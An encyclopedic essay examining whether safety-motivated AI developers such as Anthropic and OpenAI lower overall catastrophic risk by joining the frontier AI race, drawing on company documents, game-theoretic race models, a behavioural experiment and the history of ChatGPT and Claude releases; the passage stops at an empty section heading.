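# The AI race and the case for safety-minded developers joining it

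## The argument and where it comes from

Leaders of several companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) think it could end in catastrophe. In May 2023, three of them, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranks the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three continued to build AI after signing. OpenAI and Anthropic are also safety-motivated developers, meaning that their stated reason for building advanced AI is to make its arrival less dangerous.

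Safety-minded developers who join the AI race argue that powerful AI is coming whatever any one group does, so careful people should be among those building it. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, makes a version of this argument. Anthropic concedes that it occupies a "peculiar position", since it develops a technology that it thinks may be among the most dangerous in history, and calls this "a calculated bet". The bet depends on whether powerful AI is "coming regardless". If it is, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused companies in front than developers who care less about safety.

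### Frontier, lead and the two races

The frontier is the most capable general-purpose AI models that exist at a given time and, by extension, the few developers who build them. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) wrote of a "Big 4": Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Newer models soon overtake older ones, so a developer must keep building more capable models to stay at the frontier. The lead is how far the most advanced developer is ahead of the next, measured in months or in capability.

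A race to the bottom is competition in which each developer cuts precautions because its rivals might. This can happen even if no developer is reckless. If a company would like to test a model for three months but expects a competitor to test for three weeks, it may shorten its own tests to keep its customers, and the competitor can reason the same way. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that commercial incentives spur such a race. In remarks that Fortune reported, he said the pressure on his own company to survive economically while keeping its values "is just incredible".

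"Race to the top" is Amodei's phrase for competition in which one developer's good practice pushes rivals to match it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes this as "showing by example that responsible practices are possible" and then using "market-like forces" to bring the rest of the industry along. He also says it does not mean hurrying to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe one. Fortune (2025) explained the phrase, somewhat imprecisely, as companies competing to build safer systems.

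Those forces come largely from the labour market. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. His example in November 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, was interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Anthropic supported this work for three or four years without commercial use for it and published the results. Other companies then started their own teams, some because they were inspired and some, he thought, because nobody wants to look like the irresponsible one. This imitation removes Anthropic's advantage, so it has to find something new to be admired for. Amodei regards this as the mechanism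 working properly. The evidence in both places is his own recollection.

### From Altman's email to Amodei's essay

The oldest document in this line of argument is a private email that Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, sent to Musk on 25 May 2015. The compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the email, in which Altman said he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and answered "almost definitely not". He then wrote that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and added that the project would obviously support all regulation.

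A month later Altman wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement", though most of his plan dealt with ownership and control. A foundation with five governors would own the technology, and the aim was "individual empowerment", because he thought a future with AI in many hands seemed the safest. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news, because he believed it had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". At this stage the reason for joining the race was to beat Google. In his first email, Altman did not say what a careful developer might learn at the frontier or persuade its rivals to do.

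The nonprofit became OpenAI, which published the reasoning in its 2018 Charter. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It says that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal effectively with AGI's impact on society, and that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It does not explain why advocacy would fall short. OpenAI also feared that the late stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", so it promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with good values that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

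Eight years later, Altman (2026) gave a new account of what guides the company in *Our principles*. He did not repeat the sentence about the cutting edge or the promise to stop and assist, and he wrote that no AI lab "can ensure a good future alone". He also did not mention the Charter, so his text leaves it unclear whether the promise still binds OpenAI.

Amodei and several colleagues had meanwhile left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the fullest early account of their reasons, which have little in common with the worry about Google. It presents joining the race chiefly as a way to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that it exists in large part because it believes safety researchers have to work on frontier systems, inside an institution that can handle large models and also puts safety first.

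Amodei updated the argument in his second essay on pacing, at the end of November 2026. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported it as the sequel to his September call for a slowdown. Amodei described the theory behind Anthropic's founding: the company would publish safety techniques that others could adopt, attract good people by behaving responsibly so that competitors felt they had to match it, and share its analyses of risk so that the public could oversee the industry better. He now wants the industry to slow down, but he still calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks AI can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

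### The four premises

Nobody at either company has laid the argument out step by step in these documents, but it can be put as four premises:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI soon, whoever abstains.
2. The choices of the developers who build it change how dangerous it is.
3. A place at the frontier gives a developer means of lowering the risk that outsiders lack.
4. The gains from those means exceed the harm of adding another competitor.

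The conclusion is that a safety-minded group, by building frontier AI itself, makes the total risk lower than it would have been had the group not joined the race. Amodei makes this comparison when he writes that Anthropic could make the overall risk from AI smaller than it would be if the company did not exist. The conclusion holds only if *g*, the amount by which a developer's research, example and advice reduce the probability of catastrophe, is larger than *h*, the amount by which its presence in the race raises that probability. Harmlessness of the developer's own models is neither necessary nor sufficient for the conclusion to hold.

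Premise 1 combines a claim about when powerful AI will arrive with a claim about what would happen if a leading developer stayed out. On the first, Anthropic argued in 2023 that the computation used for the largest models had been growing tenfold a year, that more computation had predictably produced better models, and that training still cost far less than a big scientific project such as the Hubble Space Telescope. It put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%. These points don't directly address the second claim. For that, the documents rely on the existence of other builders, and the builder of concern has changed over the years: Google in 2015, developers "less focused on safety" in Claude's constitution, and authoritarian states in Amodei's essays. Abstention might also delay powerful AI by a year or two without preventing it. If joining gives up that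 delay, the loss belongs in *h*, so nobody can settle premise 4 without first saying how strong a version of premise 1 they hold.

Amodei defends premise 2 by arguing that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who ...", as well as on the societies that govern it. Whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the safeguards and on how the developer tested them. The risk of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully its makers trained it, how well they understand its internal workings, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

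How much a developer's choices matter also depends on how hard the problem is, which Anthropic said it did not know. It described a range of possibilities. If existing techniques already come close to solving the problem, what Anthropic does matters less. If the problem is hard but solvable, finding and spreading safe methods could decide the outcome. If it is "essentially unsolvable", nobody should build very advanced AI, and Anthropic's job would be to gather the evidence and warn people. Anthropic added that the worst case might look like the best one until very powerful systems exist.

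Premise 4 covers the downside of joining the race, which Anthropic acknowledged in 2023. The company wrote that safety-motivated research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. As a partial remedy, it generally did not publish its capabilities research (work that makes models better at tasks of any sort), to avoid speeding up the field. It called the remaining tradeoff "a balancing act" and did not quantify either risk. How much each company's arrival sped up its rivals is a historical question.

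### Research, rivals and governments

People who accept premise 3 can mean quite different things by it, depending on what they think a place at the frontier is for.

On the research reading, the necessary experiments have to be done at the frontier. Anthropic gave four reasons. The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from a written set of principles, and debate, in which models argue against each other in front of a judge. Researchers also need to see how methods and their failures change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of it. The access a paying customer has through an interface is not enough, because interpretability research and experiments with training require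 a developer's own systems. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* makes a similar claim: "Our best safety work has come from working with our most capable models." A developer who joined for this reason alone would need large models and the money to train them, but it would not need to be ahead of anyone and might not need to release a product.

The other two readings are about a "seat at the table", the influence an actor has because it builds frontier systems. If the influence is over rivals, the theory of how it works is the race to the top, and the developer has to compete for the same engineers and customers as the companies it hopes to change. OpenAI made a looser claim of the same type in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, where it cited the competition around it, including competition on safety, as a sign that its own pursuit of leadership can inspire others.

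The founding documents least develop the version of the argument based on influence over governments. The Charter's remark about advocacy hints at it, and Amodei lists advocacy for "appropriate societal guardrails" among Anthropic's aims. The idea is that officials give more weight to a company that builds the systems than to a professor or campaigner with the same opinion. This lowers risk only if officials listen and the company asks for the right things, and having good models doesn't guarantee either.

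Anthropic combines these readings in one sentence of Claude's constitution, writing that commercial success lets it do research on frontier models and have more effect on policy and industry norms. The readings are still worth keeping separate, because evidence for one may not be evidence for another. For example, a company could do excellent safety research and have no effect on its competitors.

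### Influence that exists only inside the race

One obvious objection is that a group worried about AI could do research and give advice without racing. The best answer is that its influence comes from being in the race. An institute with Anthropic's researchers and opinions but no frontier model could not win engineers away from OpenAI by offering the same work under better safeguards, and it would have no product for customers to switch to. Rivals would lose nothing by ignoring it. On this view, nobody consults a developer who is behind, and a developer who drops out loses its standing as its models age, so it has to keep up to keep its influence.

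Amodei acknowledges "a real tension" in this answer. He writes that the race to the top "works better if you are the leading company", since the leader can pull the others up with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote he adds that a company that is not in the lead can still run the race to the top, but less powerfully. He says that Anthropic has tried for six years to handle this tension, imperfectly and with many mistakes, and that it has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He thinks its record bears out the strategy overall.

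The footnote matters because, if second place gives a fair share of the influence, the case for being at the frontier is not a case for being first. Anyone who wants the lead has to show that the additional influence is worth the additional speed, and Amodei doesn't estimate either in that passage. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, seized on the admission in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He describes Anthropic as racing to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in order to race to the top as well, and so drawing its rivals into both races. He thinks this is a poor trade because the "top" Anthropic has in view is still woefully inadequate.

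## How competition lowers safety: the formal models

Mowshowitz's objection assumes that one more competitor makes the others hurry. Game theorists have built several models in which this happens. The models show which facts about a new entrant affect *h*, the harm of joining the race, but none of them estimates the risk from any actual AI company.

### A leader and its closest rival

Most later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes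 a disaster that ruins everybody. Only the winner builds the AI, so the losers' safety levels don't affect the risk.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − *e* if a rival wins without a disaster, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Losing to a team with safety *s* is therefore worth (1 − *e*)*s* on average. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) includes this formula in its extension of the model.

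Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader, A, is ahead of the next team, B, by a gap *D*. If A chooses safety *s*, B can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *D*, because it has to make up the gap by taking fewer precautions. Winning is then worth at most *s* − *D* to B, while letting A win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. B will undercut A if

*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*,

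which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. A wants to be as safe as it can be while still winning, so it chooses

*s* = *D*/*e*, or *s* = 1 if *D*/*e* is more than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. It describes a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

The formula does not include A's own values, so any leader that wants to win takes the same precautions, given the same lead over the same rival. A leader can choose total safety and still win only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity of the rival behind it. The model cannot be used to determine whether any real AI developer has had such a lead, which is a question about the industry's record.

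### More teams and more information

To find the overall danger, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. When *µ* is large, skill matters much more than corner-cutting, so a team gains little by skipping precautions. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when *µ* is 1 and all capabilities are public:

| Number of teams | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.2 |
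|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 42% | 19% |
| 3 | 75% | 53% | 26% |
| 5 | 83% | 67% | 39% |

Additional teams raise the danger because the best two teams in a large group tend to be closer together than the best two in a small one. Lower enmity reduces the danger, and can do so by enough to outweigh an additional team. For example, three teams with an enmity of 0.2 are safer than two with an enmity of 0.5. In this model, a newcomer who made the whole field less hostile could therefore make the race safer despite adding a team. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

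The rule about the number of teams has an exception. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', adding teams reduces safety when *µ* is low and improves it when *µ* is high. This is because only weak teams cut corners when *µ* is high, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

The model's most surprising result is that knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2. If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, the model gives no risk of disaster. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both teams know both. Seeing a rival close behind gives the leading team a reason to cut corners on safety. Public information can still be safer than private information when enmity and *µ* are both low.

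### An entrant that can bear to lose

Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity and mention differing enmities only as a possible refinement. The following example, which is not from their paper, extends their rule to that case. The leader has to hold off every rival, so its safety is the smallest value of *D*/*e* among them, again with a maximum of 1.

Suppose A leads B by 0.4 and B's enmity is 0.5. A can set its safety *s* as high as 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and stay in front, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. Then a third developer, C, enters the race 0.2 behind A. If C's enmity is also 0.5, A has to lower *s* to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 to stay in front, and the chance of disaster triples to 60%. C causes this even though it never wins and never builds a dangerous system. But if C's enmity is 0.2, A could stay ahead of C with *s* as high as 0.2/0.2 = 1, so B is still the rival that limits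 A, and *s* stays at 0.8. C's arrival makes no difference if it minds losing little enough, which here means an enmity of 0.25 or less.

A safety-motivated developer may have to compromise on safety even if it leads. Suppose C enters 0.2 ahead of A, and A's enmity is 0.5. However much C cares about safety, it can stay ahead only with a safety of 0.4 or less, half of what A managed before C arrived. To be totally safe and still stay ahead, C would need a lead of 0.5 over A, or a rival that did not much mind losing to it.

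Enmity in this sense measures how much a developer would mind a rival winning *safely*. A developer that distrusts its rivals only because they are careless has an enmity of 0, since it would be content to lose to a careful one. OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI was in effect a promise of low enmity. Musk's fear of DeepMind in 2016 is an example of high enmity, because he objected to what he thought DeepMind would do if it won. A company that thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first also has high enmity towards those states' developers, though it may have little towards its competitors at home.

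Developers can lower enmity by agreeing to share the prize. Bova and colleagues study a "windfall clause", under which firms promise to give a large part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. If the winner gives away a share *τ* of the prize, and the firms regard money going to those causes as a fraction *d* as bad as a disaster, their effective enmity falls from *e* to *e*(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*). If *τ* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.2, an enmity of 0.5 falls to 0.28, which raises A's safety from 0.4 to 0.72 in the example with C close behind A. Bova and colleagues found that joining such a clause can leave every firm better off, and that the benefit is greatest when the race is most dangerous. In their model, the clause takes effect only if all competitors sign. They acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to break its promise.

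### When regulation helps and when it harms

In the Oxford model, a disaster ruins everybody. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead models a race in which careless developers mainly endanger themselves. Two players race to complete *W* steps and win a prize *B*, earning a smaller income *b* in each round. A player who develops safely pays a cost in every round and moves at speed 1. A player who ignores safety pays nothing and moves at a higher speed *v*, but may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings. The probability of a setback is *p* for a player who is always unsafe, and proportionally lower for one who is unsafe only some of the time. A regulator may also catch unsafe players, who then earn nothing in that round.

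The model uses evolutionary game theory to find which strategies spread through a population whose members imitate those who earn more. Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy their opponent's previous move.

If the prize is large and near, the income along the way hardly matters, and simple arithmetic gives the main results. Two safe players finish together and split the prize, so each earns *B*/2*W* per round. Two unsafe players finish *v* times as fast and keep their winnings with probability 1 − *p*, so each earns (1 − *p*)*vB*/2*W* per round. Universal safety is better for the players as a group if

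*p* > 1 − 1/*v*.

For safety to spread, though, safe players must do better against an even mix of opponents. A safe player gets half the prize against another safe player and none of it against an unsafe one. An unsafe player takes the whole prize from a safe opponent and half of it from an unsafe one, and gets it sooner. Safety therefore spreads only if

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

When carelessness makes a developer one and a half times as fast, the two risk thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, everyone would be better off developing safely, but unsafe development prevails. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and find that regulation helps there. Above 0.78, players avoid unsafe development without regulation. Below 0.33, regulation does harm because the gains from faster development exceed the losses from setbacks.

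The recommendation can reverse when the prize is very far off and developers depend mainly on income earned along the way. Developers then tend to play safe, sometimes even where taking more risks would leave them better off. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) summarises the earlier result that, in this version of the dilemma zone, policy should encourage risky innovation instead of compliance with safety rules.

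These findings give little reason to oppose regulation of a technology that might kill people outside the race. Han and colleagues measure welfare by the players' average earnings. Their results hold when a setback also hurts the other racers, but the model does not count harm to bystanders. If it did, regulation would help at lower levels of risk than these thresholds.

In the original model, any player may meet any other. Cimpeanu and colleagues instead had a few players compete with many others while most compete with only a few, as in many real industries. Unsafe play became less common at almost all the settings they tried, and they suggest that policy could shift a whole population by acting on a well-connected minority. No other model here comes closer to the race to the top. However, the firms in this model copy whoever earns the most, so a careful firm influences the others only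 if being careful pays.

### Helping the more careful competitor

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) provides the best formal support for the safety-minded developer's argument. In its model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning but usually makes safety more expensive to achieve. The paper analyzes how the overall risk changes if someone gives one developer cheaper computing power. An investor or engineer choosing between two existing AI companies faces roughly the same problem.

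Jensen and colleagues call a player safety-conscious if it believes that safety is hard to achieve. They compared a subsidy for this player with an equal subsidy for a competitor who thinks safety is easy. Subsidizing the safety-conscious player is always better if only the winner can cause a disaster and the two players' beliefs differ enough. This result agrees with Anthropic's view that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, careful developers should be in front.

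The result depends heavily on how different the two players are. When one is only somewhat more safety-conscious than the other, helping the safer one often lowers overall safety. The result also fails if every developer in the race can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins. This seems closer to the present situation, in which several companies run powerful models at the same time.

Which player to subsidise also depends on how "safety-conscious" is defined. In an appendix, Jensen and colleagues define it instead as believing that a disaster would be very costly, which arguably better describes people who fear extinction. Under many settings of the model, it is then better to subsidise the *less* safety-conscious player. If the careful player gets the subsidy, the reckless one cuts corners to keep up, and the careful player may not be able to compensate. Subsidising the reckless player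 reduces the pressure on it to cut corners, and the careful player is less inclined than the reckless one to cut corners when its rival is subsidised.

A very large subsidy to one player improves safety in every case examined, because nobody else can then compete and the winner can spend freely on safety. Smaller subsidies can make the race closer and more dangerous. In the Oxford model, too, a player can be completely safe only with a long lead. Both models suggest that a careful developer may do harm before its lead is long enough for it to do good.

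Two other features limit what the paper can show about joining the race. The number of players is fixed, so the model can't show whether a careful developer should enter. The players also all value safety only because it protects their winnings, and Jensen and colleagues note that an agent who cared purely about safety would behave differently. A company with a safety mission might be partly like that agent, but it still has to pay for its computing power.

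### Models from 2026

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes two other recent models before presenting a new one. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They can go on racing indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace, because firms trying to hold back together each need to know that the other is doing so. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance is safest, but the teams in their model choose once and cannot react to each other.

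Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues studied fragmentation, the division of an industry among more developers, and found that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed. Anthropic's founders leaving OpenAI was partly a split of this type, though Anthropic later raised a great deal of money of its own.

Gan's model covers the "takeoff period", from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Faster research shortens the takeoff, but leaves less time for safety research to reduce the danger. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab. Otherwise, the labs compete for a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning it.

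A lab will accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces the industry's risk by enough. With *N* labs, the required reduction is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. A common rule that binds every lab, chosen to maximise their joint value, requires a reduction of only *r*. Gan uses three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a *κ* of 0.075 and a *π* of 0.5. Racing labs then need a reduction in cumulative hazard of about 8.3% a month before they will wait, 33 times as much as under the common rule.

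| Arrangement | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, speed does not affect who wins | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 69 months | 6% |

Gan separates two reasons for racing, the contest for the prize and the hazard externality, which means that each lab bears only a third of the danger it creates. Removing the contest first eliminates 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the externality eliminates only 39%. The average is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger is three times as responsive to any reward for speed.

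These numbers depend on assumptions that nobody has tested. The 75% risk at full speed comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set *κ* so that three racing labs would choose to spend half their computing power on research, so the 18-month race is an input to the model. When the full-speed risk is 25%, the contest accounts for 44% of the difference on average, which makes the externality the larger cause. Below a full-speed risk of about 12%, no value of *κ* makes the labs race as fast as Gan assumes.

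The increase from 53% to 75% when a third lab joins is the most relevant result for a would-be entrant, but it partly reflects Gan's setup. The model divides a fixed amount of danger among the labs, so each newcomer reduces the share that every other lab takes into account. In another version, where every lab adds its own danger, adding labs does not always make each one race harder. Total risk still rose with each additional lab, up to five, the most Gan tried.

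One lab can lower the risk by slowing down alone, but by much less than a common rule would. If one of the three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Gan adds that rivals' reactions depend on the size of the prize, and that slowing down slightly could even lead them to speed up.

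Gan also finds that the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if all of them immediately published everything they learned about capabilities, because each lab's research would then advance every lab equally and none could get ahead. This does not show that Anthropic is wrong to keep most of its capabilities research private, because in practice labs publish late and leave things out, and their publications also reach foreign rivals, which Gan does not model.

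### People playing the race

The models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company competing against one other company.

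In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a bonus worth £2, but a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a winner who had always played Unsafe, and proportionally lower for one who had played it less often.

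The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People played Unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their general attitude to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, did not predict their choices. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, played Unsafe 64% of the time.

The paper's title claims more than the data can support. The finding it states comes from an exploratory analysis. When both players had just played Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 26% lower for each step they were ahead, so trailing players chose it more often. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). When first-round choices were left out, the effect was about 21% and not significant (p = 0.113). Among players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction.

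The opponent's last move was a much better predictor. A player who had just played Safe had about 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had just played Unsafe rather than Safe. Players also tended to play Safe more often after their opponent did, so imitation could produce either a race to the bottom or a race to the top. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these associations do not show that one player's move caused the other's. The experiment also left out harm to third parties, which is people's main fear about AI. The behavior of strangers playing for £2 is weak evidence of how the head of an AI company would behave, but the result makes it less plausible that only unusually reckless people cut corners in a race.

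### What the models leave out

No developer in these models persuades a rival that a precaution is worthwhile, attracts engineers by being responsible, or convinces a government to pass a law. Most of the models therefore leave out the benefit of joining, *g*. They give good reasons to think that *h* is greater than zero, but they can't show that *h* is greater than *g*.

Some of the models allow for a safety-minded developer to influence its rivals. Most of them assume that safety slows a developer down, but Jensen and colleagues also consider products that sell only if they are safe, such as self-driving cars, and in that case competition does much less harm. If Amodei is right that customers and recruits reward responsible companies, a good example makes precautions less of a competitive disadvantage for every developer. In the Oxford model, persuading rivals that they could accept one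 another's success would lower their enmity.

Gan's results allow a rough calculation of how much influence an entrant would need, although Gan does not make it. A third lab that raced like the others would raise the risk from 53% to 75%. If this lab also discovered ways to make safety research one and a half times as productive, and all three labs used them, the risk would be 59%, still higher than without the third lab. If safety research became twice as productive, the risk would fall to 44%. So the entrant would have to make the whole industry's safety research between one and a half and two times as productive to offset the risk it added by entering. These figures already allow for the labs racing faster as safety improves, which cancels some of the gain.

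A similar calculation applies to influence over governments. If the third lab's advice led to a binding common rule, the risk would fall to 6%. Joining would lower the overall risk only if it had at least about a one-in-three chance of producing the rule, assuming that there would be no rule without the lab and that the three labs would race as before without a rule. Both calculations use Gan's 75% risk at full speed and assume that the entrant races as hard as its competitors.

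## What a new developer adds to the speed of the race

In Gan's model, a third racing lab shortens the takeoff by almost ten months. Whether real entrants have had an effect that large depends on what would have happened if they had stayed out of the race. A newcomer can add speed by making discoveries, drawing money and engineers into the field, provoking rivals into faster releases, or making the race look respectable. A contribution doesn't count towards *h* if somebody else would have made it at about the same time.

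### From DeepMind to ChatGPT

The chain of foundings starts with DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. OpenAI came next, and Altman's emails to Musk show that beating Google was one reason for founding it. It is much less clear that OpenAI sped up other developers in its early years, when it divided its effort among a robotic hand, a video game and other projects. The evidence that it accelerated the race begins with its language models.

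According to Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a history of OpenAI, Amodei was central to that work. He oversaw safety projects at OpenAI and wanted a model that could hold a real conversation about human values, so that people could train it with their feedback. GPT-1, OpenAI's first large language model, was too weak for this, so he worked with Alec Radford, the researcher behind it, to build GPT-2. He then argued that OpenAI should increase its lead by building a still larger model as fast as possible and not releasing it immediately. For GPT-3, he wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when a model trained on a few dozen chips was considered large. Some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually.

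In January 2020 Amodei and several colleagues who later joined him at Anthropic published their "scaling laws", which relate a language model's performance to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. In 2017, as part of a safety project, Paul Christiano, Amodei, Jan Leike and others had published a method for training AI systems on people's choices between pairs of behaviours. Developers later used it to make language models more useful, turning models that merely continued a text into assistants that follow instructions.

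Some of Anthropic's critics in the AI safety movement regard all of this as capabilities research under a safety label, and its researchers as accelerationists in practice. They add that the safety gain was small because any company selling a chatbot would have trained it to behave acceptably anyway. That may be right, but those companies would then have needed something like the 2017 method, so the critics can blame less of the acceleration on it.

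Hao reports mixed reactions to GPT-3, which OpenAI opened to outside developers in June 2020. DeepMind put more resources into language models. Google's research chief, Jeff Dean, proposed pooling the company's scattered efforts to train one giant model, but its leaders did not take up the idea. Meta's executives turned down similar requests from their researchers. Large Chinese companies treated language models as one project among many.

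Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which is the chain's clearest case of one developer making others hurry. Google's leaders declared a "code red", merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other main AI group, and had the combined laboratory develop what became Gemini. Chinese companies and investors began spending seriously on very large models.

We can only infer how long the other developers would have waited without ChatGPT. Critics guess that OpenAI brought such a product forward by at least a few years. Google had invented the transformer, the design GPT models use, but five years later its leaders still had not bet the company on scaling it up. Hao also concluded that before ChatGPT nobody else, even in Silicon Valley, was ready to spend without limit. But researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta were already asking for the resources to scale up, and some other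 success might have persuaded their employers. Anthropic had also built a chatbot by then but had not released it.

### Anthropic's restraint and its end

Anthropic trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022. It wrote in *Core views on AI safety* that it chose to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it, and that it began deploying Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It released Claude publicly in March 2023.

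Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude is the closest thing to a test of premise 1 in these companies' history. ChatGPT came out six to eight months after Claude was trained, so if Claude could have set off the same boom, Anthropic's restraint delayed it by at most that long. A delay of months fits the view that one developer's abstention achieves little. But the test isn't clean, because OpenAI ended the delay with a line of models that Anthropic's founders had helped build. If they had never scaled up GPT-3, perhaps neither chatbot would have been ready in 2022.

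Several people understood the restraint to be a lasting policy. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, got the impression from talking to Amodei that Anthropic was committed to not advancing the frontier. The writer Gwern, who spoke with Amodei in October 2022, remembered a more detailed plan, in which Anthropic would build frontier models for research, release only second-best ones, and wait for somebody else to move first. Anthropic's first releases fitted this description, since Claude 2 was weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, did not fit it, and Anthropic itself presented the model as an advance on the frontier. The company has since released frontier models routinely.

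The dates and details of Anthropic's releases are public, but the evidence for the promise is people's recollections of private conversations. Some Anthropic employees say the company never made an explicit commitment and only described its priorities at the time. Critics answer that leaving an investor with a false impression about this is serious even if nobody intended it, and that Anthropic should at least have announced the change. They also doubt that anything in its governance would prevent another change. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, is supposed to protect the mission, but the company's agreement with its investors is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether those directors could dismiss the chief executive.

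Anthropic's move to releasing frontier models matters more for the speed of the race than whether the move broke a promise. A developer that releases only what its rivals already have gives them little to copy or fear. Defenders of the move argue that a company that lags behind can neither pay for frontier research nor do it. Some critics reply that a somewhat weaker model might earn nearly as much, especially with a better product around it. Anthropic took roughly that approach until 2024 and survived, though training a model cost far less then.

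### Money, people and respectability

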